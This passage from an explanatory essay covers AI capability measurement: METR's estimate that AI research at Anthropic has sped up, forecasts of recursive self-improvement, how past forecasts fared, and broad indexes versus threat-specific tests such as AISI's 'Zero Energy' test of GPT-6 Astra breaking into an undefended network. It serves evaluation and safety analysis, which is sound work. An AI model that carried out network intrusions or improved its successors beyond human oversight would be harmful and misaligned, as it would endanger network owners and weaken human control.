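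Anthropic has used an overall index more directly, combining its own benchmarks with public ones to track how capability changes over time. According to the method notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company's version originated in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when stronger safeguards are necessary.

METR used this index in November to assess how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3. At those rates, a year of progress at the earlier pace would take between four and nine months.

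METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence. The index alone can't show the cause, because more computing power or better training data would also make scores rise faster. The size of the acceleration also depends on equal steps on the index being equal steps in capability, which is doubtful. Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away. That forecast depends on both the spacing of the scale and the causal explanation being right.

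Research also depends on steps that models do poorly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a research project ten times as fast as people but can't speed up the rest. The project then finishes about five times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would finish only ten times as fast. A benchmark that covered only the nine-tenths would miss this limit. But the limit could disappear quickly if models learned to choose good research directions.

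### How past forecasts turned out

People have usually underestimated AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did so to a lesser extent, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd estimates that the companies reached $100 billion by July.

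Todd was more bullish about AI progress than most, but he expected models to score only 32% on the maths benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. The miss looks smaller when measured in time. If FrontierMath had the same slope as ARC-AGI, going from 32% to 94% would take about 17 ECI points, or a little over a year of progress at the recent rate. On steep benchmarks, a moderate error about the pace of progress can put a forecast off by 62 percentage points.

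A forecast can be hard to judge if the test changes. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction, but METR had replaced many of its tasks by then, so the match doesn't show that her January forecast was right about the models.

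Her March estimate was also very uncertain. The interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equivalent to 13 months of progress at the current pace. The old tasks could no longer measure the best models well.

Todd's results are a reason to take forecasts of fast progress seriously, but they cover only one period, when progress was unusually quick. Most of the predictions were about benchmarks and revenue, and even perfect forecasts of both would not have shown whether GPT-6 Astra could break into Zero Energy.

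### Early warning and threat-specific tests

The best argument for a broad index is that it can warn of dangers before anyone has built a test for them. Threat-specific tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. AISI had less than eight months between the April result and the Zero Energy report. At the current pace METR measures, time horizons roughly quadruple over that period. Having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, which could cost more than a million dollars.

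Specific tests can also saturate, unlike an index that keeps gaining harder benchmarks. Once a model always breaks into Zero Energy, AISI can't use that test to tell whether the model's successor is better at such attacks.

An index can provide this kind of warning even if the distances between its scores aren't meaningful. A developer could rerun its dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model sets a record. GPT-6 Astra was near the top of the general rankings, so this rule would have selected it for testing. A rule based on points would also work, as long as nobody treats the points as units of danger. Retesting after every 5 ECI points would mean testing about every four months at the recent rate of progress, or every two months if progress were twice as fast.

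But the warning is too vague to show which safeguards a model needs, because an 11-point rise might come from better maths, better programming or a new ability to complete long attacks. A specialised model, such as one that designs proteins, could also become dangerous without setting any record.

Decisions about safeguards should therefore rest on tests of complete attacks, and evaluators should also record success on each step where they can. They should choose the test conditions as carefully as the tasks. Zero Energy measured what the Astra models could do against a network that nobody was defending. AISI would have to repeat the test with a security team defending the network to learn how much protection the team provides.
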